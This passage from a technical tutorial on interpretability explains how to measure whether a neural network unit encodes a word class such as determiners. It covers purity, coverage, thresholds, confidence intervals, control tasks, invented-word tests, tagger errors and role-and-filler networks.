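| the | 550 | 500 (91%) | 385 (70%) |
| a, an | 250 | 170 (68%) | 175 (70%) |
| all other determiners | 200 | 30 (15%) | 140 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |

If both versions have 30 false alarms, all seven figures calculated from the four counts are identical. Yet the even version treats determiners alike, while the uneven one is largely a unit for articles. An observer would find this difference only by counting each word separately.

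For words that belong to several classes, such as "that", the count should be separate for each tag.

### Moving the threshold

All of these figures change with the threshold. Suppose Unit A's activation runs from 0 to 1 and the counts so far used a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might give the following:

| Threshold | Selecting tokens | Determiners among them | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
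| 0.9 | 301 | 300 | 0.997 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 730 | 700 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 2,375 | 950 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| none | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Raising the threshold can only remove tokens, so coverage never rises. Purity usually rises, because a unit that tracks determiners has most of its weak activations on other words. But purity would fall if the unit's highest activations were on "of", because a high threshold would keep "of" and discard the determiners. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, which uses the same two measures in biology, notes that one measure need not fall as the other rises.

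A plot of purity against coverage, with one point for each threshold, is called a precision-recall curve. For Unit A the curve starts near the top left, stays high until coverage reaches about 0.7, and then drops steeply. The area under it sums up the unit without committing to one threshold. A simple way to calculate the area is to go from the highest threshold to the lowest and multiply each purity by the coverage gained at that step:

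area = Σ (coverageᵢ − coverageᵢ₋₁) × purityᵢ.

With the six thresholds in the table, this comes to 0.30 × 0.997 + 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.86. A unit unrelated to determiners would have a purity of about 0.10 at every threshold, and so an area of about 0.10.

The ROC curve, an older and more familiar plot, has coverage on one axis and f on the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that it can be deceptive when one class is much larger than the other. For example, at a threshold of 0.1, Unit A covers 95% of the determiners and is active on only 16% of the other tokens, but that 16% is 1,425 tokens, more than all the determiners together. The area under Unit A's ROC curve is 0.96, which barely reflects this large number of false positives.

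Testing a unit on equal numbers of determiners and other tokens can inflate its purity. With 1,000 of each, the same arithmetic gives Unit A a purity of about 0.86 at the 0.1 threshold, instead of 0.40. Balanced samples are convenient for training a probe, but purity measured on them is a poor estimate of purity in ordinary text.

No threshold is best for every purpose. In the table, 0.3 gives the highest IoU, but someone using the unit to find determiners automatically might prefer 0.7. Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by selecting a fixed share of tokens, such as the top 5%. At 5%, however, purity can't exceed 0.20 for a class that makes up 1% of the text.

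### Choosing on one text and measuring on another

A researcher who tries many thresholds and reports the best one will overstate how good the unit is, because the best result is partly luck. The problem is worse when the unit itself was found by a search. Suppose determiners make up 10% of tokens, and 4,096 units unrelated to grammar each have a threshold that only three tokens exceed. The probability that a unit's three tokens are all determiners is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so about four of the units would have a purity of 1.00. On new text, their purity would be about 0.10.

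The remedy is to choose the unit and threshold on one text and measure share and purity on another. Bondielli and colleagues picked their groups of latents on GUM's training portion and tested them on a separate one. Gurnee and colleagues also calculated their scores on held-out data. Dividing a corpus by document is safer than dividing it by sentence, since sentences from the same document share topics, names and phrases.

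If there is too little text to divide, a researcher can at least allow for the search. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on the error in purity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured purity is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true value, where n is the number of tokens that select the unit. For Unit C, n is 100, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.14. When a researcher compares a unit with several labels and keeps the best, δ has to be divided by the number of labels. For all 17 Universal Dependencies tags, the bound for Unit C grows to 0.18. The same reasoning applies to a search through 4,096 units for one class, where it would be about 0.25.

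The statistical penalty for searching grows slowly with the number of comparisons the researcher actually made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every comparison, including unreported ones.

### How certain a purity is

The precision of a purity estimate depends on n, the number of tokens the unit selects, not on the length of the text. Yan and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. For coverage, it is the number of tokens in the class. Unit C's purity is therefore estimated from 100 tokens and its coverage from 2,000. For a rare class, coverage can be the less reliable estimate. It was much less reliable than purity in simulations by Yan and colleagues, where a unit was active on 5% of inputs and the label applied to one input in a thousand.

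The bound above holds for any true purity, which makes it wide. A confidence interval is usually narrower. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion p is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ),

but it fails for exactly the units that look best. When p is 1, its width is zero, so a unit that was active on ten tokens, all determiners, would seem to have a purity of exactly 1.00 with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated scores of language models. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer cases they did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

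[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

| Unit | Determiners or predicates / selecting tokens | Purity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 / 730 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| B | 550 / 550 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| C | 82 / 100 | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| A unit active on ten determiners only | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

The last row is the most useful because it shows that ten out of ten is compatible with a purity of 0.72, and so is weaker evidence than Unit A's 700 out of 730.

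### Five hundred tokens of "the"

These intervals are calculated as if every token were a separate piece of evidence, but tokens of the same word are not independent. If a unit is active on the first hundred tokens of "the", it will probably be active on the next hundred too, so counting them adds little evidence about determiners in general.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage. If the answers within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. On one reading test, allowing for the groups made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) three times as large. Miller's formula is

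SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is now the number of scores, s_ic is score i in group c and s̄ is the mean score. For a unit's coverage, the score is 1 if a determiner selects the unit and 0 if it does not, and each word is a group.

Unit B is an extreme case. Its coverage of 0.55 has an ordinary standard error of 0.016. If we treat "a" and "an" as one word and assume that the 200 other determiners are spread evenly over ten words, the formula gives a standard error of 0.29, about 18 times as large. The error is so much larger because the coverage depends almost entirely on how the unit responds to a single word.

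A quicker estimate uses the design effect, a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the average number of tokens per word and ρ is the correlation between tokens of the same word. Suppose the 730 tokens that Unit A selects belong to 20 words, an average of 36.5 each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is about 19, so the 730 tokens give about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval for purity widens from 0.94–0.97 to 0.85–0.99. The true design effect is larger if "the" accounts for most of the tokens, because the formula assumes that each word has a similar number of tokens.

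Whether to group by word depends on the question. *GYROval* also cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the right grouping depends on how the sample was drawn. If we want to predict Unit A's purity on more English text of the same kind, we treat the text as a sample of documents. Grouping by document is then enough, because "the" will be just as common in the next document. Grouping by word is appropriate if we want to know whether the unit would respond to determiners that happened to be rare in this text, since we are then treating the text as a sample of words.

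For determiners, however, even the grouped error is rough. According to *GYROval*, a common rule is to rely on such errors only when there are at least about 50 groups, and with fewer they tend to be too small. GUM has only 29 types of determiner. For a closed class, listing each word's share is therefore more informative than giving an interval. For nouns or verbs, which have thousands of types, a researcher can repeatedly resample whole words at random and see how much the figures vary, as *evalci* does with groups of questions.

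Yan and colleagues resample the test data 100 times, find the unit's best label in each sample, and report a set of labels that includes the best one in at least 95 samples. They tested this on image networks, but applying it to grammatical labels would be straightforward. If "determiner" were the best label in 60 samples and "article" in the other 40, the unit's description would include both.

### Precision and recall can swap names

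Most researchers call purity "precision" and coverage "recall". Gurnee and colleagues do so, treating the unit as a classifier for the class. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms, calling P(concept | active) recall and P(active | concept) precision.

Oikarinen and colleagues reverse the terms because they treat a label as a prediction of the unit's activation. Recall is then the share of the unit's active tokens to which the label applies. They acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary and that other work differs, and their later paper, with Yan as first author, returns to the common usage. Readers should therefore check the denominator of a reported "recall of 0.96" before comparing it with other results. The reversal doesn't affect F1 or IoU, because both treat false alarms and misses the same way.

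Area under the precision-recall curve has a similar complication, because it depends on which threshold moves. The curve for Unit A came from moving the unit's threshold, but the main version used by Oikarinen and colleagues keeps that threshold fixed and moves the one on the label's score. A person or program may give graded scores ("probably a determiner"), but treebank tags are only 0 or 1. With treebank tags, the curve in this version has just two points and adds little to purity and coverage.

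### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 scores that researchers use or could use to judge how well a label fits a unit. In their example of a neuron that is active on pets, the label "dog" has a purity of 0.67 and a coverage of 1, while "animal" has a purity of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. Of the three labels "dog", "animal" and "pet", only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

They turned this into two general tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the correct labels, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall both times. Applied to Unit A, the tests have these expected results:

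| Labels | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1,000 determiners | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Half removed: 500 labels | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Extra added: 2,000 labels | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Purity doesn't react to the extra labels, and coverage doesn't react to the missing ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from image and language networks in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. They counted how often each score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it did so for over 90% of the units in every test. The results for some of the scores on real units were:

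| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 99% | 0% | no |
| Coverage | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | no |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |

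Only the five scores marked "yes" passed, out of 18. The version of the precision-recall area that moves the unit's own threshold was borderline. It passed on the real units and failed only in a simulation where the label applied to about half of all inputs, which is not a concern for determiners.

Rarity explains most of the failures. If a unit and its label apply to one token in 10,000, removing half the labels changes accuracy by only 0.00005. Many sparse autoencoder latents are this rare, so a score that works well for a common class may be useless for them.

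Correlation and cosine similarity have the advantage of using the activations themselves, without a threshold. Correlation measures how closely the activation rises and falls with the label, after subtracting the average of each. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without the subtraction, so adding a constant to every activation changes it. Oikarinen and colleagues have some reservations about it for this reason. They also tested the scores on units whose correct label was known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and checked how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. IoU and F1 reached 0.81, and purity 0.67.

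Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as a minimum requirement. The tests use random changes to the labels, though replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave nearly the same results. They also judge scores one at a time. Purity and coverage each fail the tests alone, but together they contain all the information in IoU and also show whether a unit selects tokens outside the category or misses tokens in it. It makes sense to rank units by a score that passes the tests, then use purity and coverage to describe the top units.

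### Why the top examples are not enough

A popular way to interpret a unit is to read the twenty or so tokens that activate it most and ask what they have in common. This method uses only two of the four counts, hits and false alarms, and only at a very high threshold. It therefore estimates purity but cannot detect misses.

The top twenty tokens for Units A and B might all be "the". An observer who called both of them determiner units would be right about every example, even though B ignores "a", "this" and "every". The top examples also overstate a unit's purity: Unit A's is 0.997 for its strongest 301 tokens but 0.85 for its strongest 1,000.

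Adding a few random tokens does not fully solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on samples of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and it failed the extra-labels test because half of each sample still came from a tiny fraction of the data. They attribute the popularity of top examples partly to the effort of labeling by hand, since reading only the inputs that activate a unit takes much less work than reading everything.

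There is a cheap correction, which is to sample the two groups separately and scale each back to its real size. Suppose nobody had tagged the invented text. A researcher could label 100 of the 730 tokens that select Unit A and 500 of the 9,270 that do not. If 96 of the first sample and 16 of the second were determiners, the estimates would be

hits ≈ 0.96 × 730 = 701

misses ≈ (16 / 500) × 9,270 = 297

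coverage ≈ 701 / (701 + 297) = 0.70.

This method takes 600 labels instead of 10,000. The estimate of the misses is fairly rough because it is based on only 16 tokens, but it would easily distinguish a coverage of 0.70 from one of 0.04. The method is especially useful for categories that no standard tag set contains, such as predicates.

### Reporting a unit

A researcher who wants to report a unit in a way that others can check could proceed as follows:

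1. Write down the class and its doubtful members before looking at any activations. For determiners, this means deciding whether "its" counts.
2. Divide the text by document into two parts. Choose the unit and its threshold on one part only.
3. Count the four cells on the other part and print all four numbers, so that readers can calculate whatever score they prefer.
4. Give purity next to the base rate, with a Wilson interval, and give coverage next to the selection rate. Add IoU or correlation for comparison with other units.
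5. List the per-word shares of the most common members of the class and of several rare ones. Include the most frequent false alarms.
6. Read the false alarms and a sample of the misses. An automatic tagger with 97% accuracy makes about 300 errors in 10,000 tokens, ten times the number of Unit A's false alarms, so some of the apparent errors may be the tagger's.
7. State how many units, classes and thresholds the search covered.

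## Telling a word-class unit from a word detector

The invented Unit B, which responds only to "the", has perfect purity for determiners, and a detector for "the" would do almost as well on real text. Universal Dependencies lists 9,096 tokens of lowercase "the" in the GUM treebank, and 9,094 of them are determiners, so the detector would have a purity of 0.9998 and a coverage of 0.52. In EWT, another English treebank, the figures would be 0.999 and 0.49. Role 9 has a purity of 0.96, which is lower than that of this single-word detector.

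A word detector responds to one or a few particular words rather than to their class. Bondielli and colleagues point out that when a class has only a handful of unchanging forms, a small group of units can cover it without any abstraction, with each unit responding to one form.

High purity for determiners therefore shows that a unit represents determiners only if several assumptions hold, and each could be false even if the others are true.

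| Premise | What might be true instead | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Many different determiners select the unit | It responds to "the" | List the words |
| The match extends to words that played no part in choosing the unit | The researcher picked a unit that fits a few frequent words | Hold out word types |
| The activation depends on how a word is used | The unit responds to a longer list of words | Words with two classes, invented words |
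| Nothing else that determiners share explains the activation | The unit responds to a position or a neighbouring word | Vary position and neighbours |
| The labels are correct | The tagger and the unit make the same errors, or the tagger is wrong where the unit is right | Check labels by hand |

### Listing and holding out words

The per-word shares reveal the simplest word detectors, but two summary figures help when the list is long. The first is coverage without the most frequent word. Without "the", the uneven version of the invented Unit A covers 44% of the remaining determiners, and the even version still covers 70%. The second is the average of the per-word shares, with every word type counted equally. A detector for "the" would score only 3% on GUM's 29 determiner types. This average should include only types that reach a minimum frequency, because the 29 include slips such as "and"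 for "an".

A researcher can go further by choosing the unit with some words and testing it on others. For example, they could use "the", "a" and "some" to choose the unit and its threshold, then measure its coverage on "every", "each" and "no". Words outside the class need to be split in the same way. Splitting the corpus by document does not keep the words separate, because "the" would appear in both parts. Bondielli and colleagues tested their latents on new tokens from the same treebank but did not hold out word types.

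Testing a probe on held-out words guards well against memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) describes an ideal memoriser, which looks up each word's label in the training text and gives unknown words the most common label. It would label every held-out determiner "not a determiner".

For a single unit, holding out words is a weaker test. It shows that the researcher did not pick the unit to fit those words, but all of them appeared in the network's training data, so the network could have learned the complete list. In open classes, the held-out words may also share an ending with the others, so a unit that responds to "-tion" would pass a test on held-out nouns if enough of them ended that way.

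### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word type in the Penn Treebank a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data, and applied it to all tokens of that word. If "walk" drew the tag for prepositions, every "walk" became a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with this control task, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

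selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers. The untrained network in the last row uses ELMo's word vectors, but its recurrent layer has not been trained to use context.

| Probe | Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
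| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so the more powerful probe mostly gains capacity to memorise. The untrained network comes within a point of ELMo on real tags, which shows that a probe can get nearly the same accuracy from word identity alone. ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so probes have to rely more on what the network has computed from context.

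Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used selectivity to check their choice of neurons. A linear probe using only the 400 highest-ranked of the 9,984 neurons in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, was 95.9% accurate, compared with 96.0% using all of them, while selectivity rose from 14 to 32. They took this as a sign that the smaller probe memorises less. But some of the rise would be expected with any 400 neurons, because a probe with fewer inputs has fewer weights in which to store random tags.

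Control tasks have drawn two objections. The first, from Pimentel and colleagues, is that they remove ambiguity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the real and control accuracies come from different kinds of task. The second is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy also varies by network in Hewitt and Liang's results, but there it is highest for the untrained network. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Bondielli and colleagues ran such a control on sparse autoencoder latents, and the real tags scored well above the control tags.

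A single unit has no trained weights that could store random tags, but a researcher can adapt the idea by building a false class that keeps "the" and replaces every other determiner with a random word of similar frequency. Unit B, which responds only to "the", covers 55% of both the real class and the false one. The even version of Unit A covers 70% of the real class but only about 40% of the false one.

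### One spelling, two classes

A complete list of determiners and a true determiner unit can give the same results on every test so far. They differ on words such as "that", which are determiners only some of the time. The useful measure is a difference between two shares:

context effect = P(selected | "that" as determiner) − P(selected | "that" in other classes).

For a word detector this is zero, whatever its purity. For an ideal determiner unit it is one.

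Searching for units by purity tends to select ones that ignore these informative words. If a unit responded to the spelling "that" as well as to the articles, it would gain 233 hits and 2,036 false alarms in GUM. A unit that ignores "that" will therefore rank higher than one that responds to every use of it, although neither distinguishes between those uses.

The test sentences have to suit the network. If it reads from left to right, its input up to and including "that" is the same in "I know that dog" and "I know that dogs bite", so a unit's failure to separate the two uses at that word is no evidence against its being a word-class unit.

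Bondielli and colleagues found that latents chosen for verbs were also active on nouns in pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink", which suggests that these latents partly follow the word itself. Automatic taggers also confuse nouns and verbs. *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (Elkahky, Webster and colleagues, 2018) collected over 30,000 difficult examples from real text. Taggers that differed by less than a percentage point on newspaper text scored between 57% and 75% on these examples. Adding contextual word vectors and targeted training data raised the best tagger to only 89%, so a noun-verb test needs labels from people.

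### Invented words

An invented word has no entry on any list. In "I saw a blick", English speakers know at once that "blick" is a noun, and they can go on to say "The blick jumped". Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted an experiment on infants to see whether BERT can do the same:

1. They took two tokens that BERT had never used and put each into one sentence that revealed its class, such as "A w1 needs two people" and "She w2 at the group". The sentences had the same length, with the new word in the same position.
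2. They trained BERT on these two sentences, but allowed only the vectors of the two new words to change.
3. They gave BERT new sentences with a gap, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the word of the right class.

In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) later examined where the new vectors ended up. In a two-dimensional summary of BERT's word vectors, a new noun had moved towards known nouns, and a new adjective towards known adjectives. They then gave new words random vectors from these regions, without any training. The table shows accuracy in both experiments, where guessing would give 50%.

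| Classes | Vectors learned from one sentence each | Vectors drawn from the region of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88% | 81% |
| Noun and adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Noun and adverb | 67% | 89% |
| Verb and adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Verb and adverb | 79% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71% | 93% |

Kim and Smolensky say success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for abstraction, because a network could pass by treating "blick" by analogy with one familiar noun. They proposed looking for a whole region of vectors that work equally well, and the second column is evidence for such regions. BERT also learned slowly, needing an average of 51 passes through the two sentences at a high learning rate.

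Misra and Kim conclude that abstraction and stored examples can be compatible. A network can behave as if it had a category because its vectors for new words are close to those for words it already knows. This makes the distinction between a word-class unit and a word detector less clear. A unit that responds to "blick" because the word's vector resembles those of many known nouns is detecting more than a fixed list of words, even if it has no rule for nouns.

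These experiments test the whole network. To test a unit, a researcher would record its activation on "blick" in noun and verb positions. The researcher should first check that the network treats the word as a noun in the noun positions and a verb in the verb positions, because otherwise an inactive unit means little. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) includes a suitable check. For an invented verb such as "pilked", it compares the probabilities of 200 sentences that use the word as a verb with those of 200 that use it as a noun or adjective, and keeps the version of the word's vector that gives the largest difference.

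Invented words are less useful for testing determiner units. In "blick dogs bark", "blick" could as easily be an adjective, and English gains new determiners so rarely that even a network with a real determiner class might not assign an invented word to it.

Another version replaces the familiar words around the ones of interest. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences to predict which words are grammatically linked. They then tested the probes on EWT sentences in which they had swapped content words for pseudowords with the same grammatical form, much as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The share of links that one type of probe found fell by 15.4 percentage points, averaged over three language models, so the probes had evidently relied partly on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that the drop may reflect a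 weakness in the probes rather than the models, since the probes were not trained on such sentences.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, also provide evidence about whether networks start from lists. They followed a small version of the language model GPT-2 through its training, comparing verbs like "give", where "to the" usually introduces a recipient, with verbs like "go", where it introduces a place. They averaged the model's next-word predictions for each verb and measured how much these averages differed between verbs. Differences between the two classes appeared 50 training steps before differences among verbs of the same class. For another two classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. In a simulated learner that only counted which words occur with each verb, individual verbs diverged before the classes did. These results make a gradually assembled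 word list a less natural default explanation, but the study concerns predictions about verbs, not single units or determiners.

### Position and neighbours

A unit can pass the "drink" test without representing verbs. A unit that responds to any word after "to" would be active on "drink" in "to drink" and inactive on it in "the drink", but it would also be active on "London" in "to London". A supposed determiner unit might respond to any word after a preposition, or to the first word of a sentence. Bondielli and colleagues found latents that respond to the first token regardless of its class.

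Contrasting sentences can separate these explanations. "Dogs bark" puts a noun first, and "Yesterday the dogs barked" puts the determiner second. In a large corpus, a researcher can calculate purity and coverage separately for each position and for tokens that follow the same word.

Simple baselines show how much position can explain. One of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's baselines for grammatical links joined each word to the next, regardless of what the words were. On the nonsense sentences, it scored 0.584 on the measure used for one type of probe, slightly above the 0.580 for GPT-2. The corresponding baseline for a determiner unit would predict the class from a token's position alone, and the unit should clearly beat it.

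### The "Doctor Who" cases

Palangi and colleagues did not run a full set of these tests on their role network, but a large group of questions about *Doctor Who* gave them a natural test of context. "Doctor Who" is usually a proper noun, as in "Doctor Who travels" or "the first Doctor Who serial". In "does the first Doctor Who see", it is a common noun, because there are several Doctors. The researchers interpret role 7 as marking the common-noun use, and compare it with the Stanford tagger's labels for "Doctor":

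| True use | Tokens | Both right | Only role 7 right | Only tagger right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | 18 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Proper noun | 167 | 129 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 185 | 134 | 44 | 5 | 2 |

Role 7 makes 7 errors and the tagger makes 46. A detector for the spelling would treat all 185 tokens alike, so it could not make as few as 7 errors. The tagger is a poor standard here, because calling every case a proper noun would produce only 18 errors. The fairer comparison is therefore 7 against 18. The small counts are slightly uncertain, because Palangi and colleagues separately count 19 phrases of the type "the first Doctor Who" used as common nouns, one more than their table contains.

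Because the role values come from the left-to-right half of the network, any difference in them between "the first Doctor Who serial" and "the first Doctor Who" as a person must come from words earlier in the question. The difference could reflect grammar, but it could also reflect a recurring phrase.

For "Who", the relevant role is role 1, which covers question phrases. The tagger gets all 167 proper-noun cases wrong, while the network keeps "Who" out of role 1 in 81% of them. In the same group of questions, "Who" is a question word 30 times, and the network assigns it role 1 every time. In "Who is the producer of Doctor Who?", the network assigns role 1 only to the first "Who". The context effect is therefore 1.00 − 0.19 = 0.81, whereas a word detector's would be zero. A very simple rule, such as leaving role 1 inactive after "Doctor", could account for much of this effect.

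Symbol 52 covers all 1,062 uses of "who" as the main question word. Most of these open the sentence, but 18 do not, which provides a partial control for position. The symbol for the name is less exact, covering 126 of the 169 name uses but also 26 of the 45 relative pronouns, as in "the actor who".

In phrases such as "to Doctor Who", the tagger labels "Doctor" as a verb in four of five cases, while role 17, the predicate role, stays near zero in all five. This is almost no evidence that role 17 distinguishes the name from a verb, because the network assigns role 17 to only 4% of verbs. Five real verbs would probably all lack it too (0.96⁵ is about 0.82). A useful comparison would need sentences such as "to doctor the results" in which role 17 is active on the verb.

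Together, the cases show that roles 1 and 7 depend on context as well as spelling. But all 185 tokens come from a single phrase, so they are weak evidence about other nouns. Palangi and colleagues also scored their interpretation of role 7 on the same cases they used to form it. Testing this interpretation on "the first Batman" and "the first Batman film" would show whether the role follows a grammatical distinction or a pattern specific to this set of questions.

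### When the labels are wrong

The same questions show how badly an automatic tagger can distort purity, and in both directions. Let p be a unit's true purity. Among the tokens that select it, let s be the share of true members of the class that the tagger labels correctly, and u the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Then

measured purity = p × s + (1 − p) × u.

Role 7 selects 15 tokens of "Doctor", of which 13 are common nouns, so its true purity is 0.87. The tagger tags only 5 of those 13 as common nouns, and wrongly tags one of the other two as a common noun, so purity measured from its tags would be 6/15, or 0.40.

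Role 1 shows the opposite error if, for illustration, we treat it as a unit for question words. It selects the 30 genuine cases of "Who" and about 32 that belong to the name, so its true purity is 0.48. The tagger labels all the name cases as question words, so if it also labels the genuine ones correctly, the measured purity is 1.00.

Shared errors like these are likely whenever a unit and a tagger use the same cue, such as spelling. A tagger's overall accuracy does not reveal them, because errors cluster in particular classes. UCREL, the Lancaster University group that reported on the tagging of the British National Corpus, states that some tags in the corpus are always correct and others are often wrong.

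Labels checked by people also contain errors. Manning (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, examined the mistakes that good taggers still make. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, in 58% of them the right answer was unclear or the reference label was inconsistent or wrong. Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, looked for labeling errors by finding repeated word sequences whose tags differ.

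A fair check of a unit rereads a random sample of its hits as well as its false alarms, the words it fires on that the tagger puts in another class. Rereading the false alarms alone can only raise the unit's measured purity, because each correction turns a false alarm into a hit. Errors that the unit and the tagger share are counted as hits, so finding them requires the sample of hits.

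## Grammatical roles in later role-and-filler networks

Palangi and colleagues found their determiner and predicate roles in a single question-answering network with 20 roles. Later, overlapping groups of researchers, most of which included Smolensky, built role-and-filler networks for other tasks and looked for word classes in those too. Some let the network compute a new role vector for every word, and others gave it dozens or thousands of roles. Each group also measured agreement with word classes differently, so the figures have to be converted before they can be compared.

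### Unbinding a caption, word by word

Binding combines a word with a role, and unbinding gets the word back out. If S is the matrix for a whole sentence and u is the unbinding vector of one role, the filler of that role is

f = S u.

This works exactly if multiplying u by the vector of its own role gives 1 and multiplying it by the vector of any other role gives 0. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Without its verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

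S = cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 2 0] + [3 3; 1 1] = [4 3; 3 1].

The unbinding vector for the subject is (1, −1), since 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. The product S u is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the vector for "cats".

In *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*, Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) built a network that writes image captions this way. One LSTM turns the image into a matrix S and updates S after each word. A second LSTM produces an unbinding vector u for the next word. The network multiplies S by u and picks a word whose vector matches the result. It has no list of roles, because each of the 625 numbers in u can take any value between −1 and 1. S need not be a sum of bindings, and Huang and colleagues do not claim to prove that it is. They reason that if the network works roughly as designed, u encodes what kind of word comes next and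 S encodes which word it is.

Role 9 of the question-answering network responds to a word the network has just read, whereas an unbinding vector comes before its word and so cannot respond to that word's spelling. But the second LSTM receives the previous word, which often indicates the class of the next one. After "a", for example, a noun or an adjective is very likely.

### Two clusters and ten clusters

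Huang and colleagues had no list of roles to inspect, so they grouped the unbinding vectors by k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k points as centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. They ran it on about 1.2 million vectors from the training images, without using any tags. Then they captioned 5,000 test images, assigned each word's vector to the nearest centre, and tagged the words automatically. Each cluster can therefore serve as a unit that is active for a token when the cluster's centre is the nearest to the token's vector.

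With k = 2, one cluster took mostly nouns and the words that go with them, and the other took verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. The first word of a caption, always a determiner, could fall in either. For the other positions, the shares of each class in its expected cluster were:

| Words | Tokens | Expected cluster | Share in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 16,683 | noun-like | 0.969 |
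| Indefinite articles | 7,248 | noun-like | 0.981 |
| Adjectives | 2,543 | noun-like | 0.880 |
| Definite articles | 797 | noun-like | 0.956 |
| Pronouns | 462 | noun-like | 0.957 |
| Prepositions and conjunctions | 8,184 | verb-like | 0.960 |
| Verbs | 3,558 | verb-like | 0.958 |
| Adverbs | 13 | verb-like | 0.615 |

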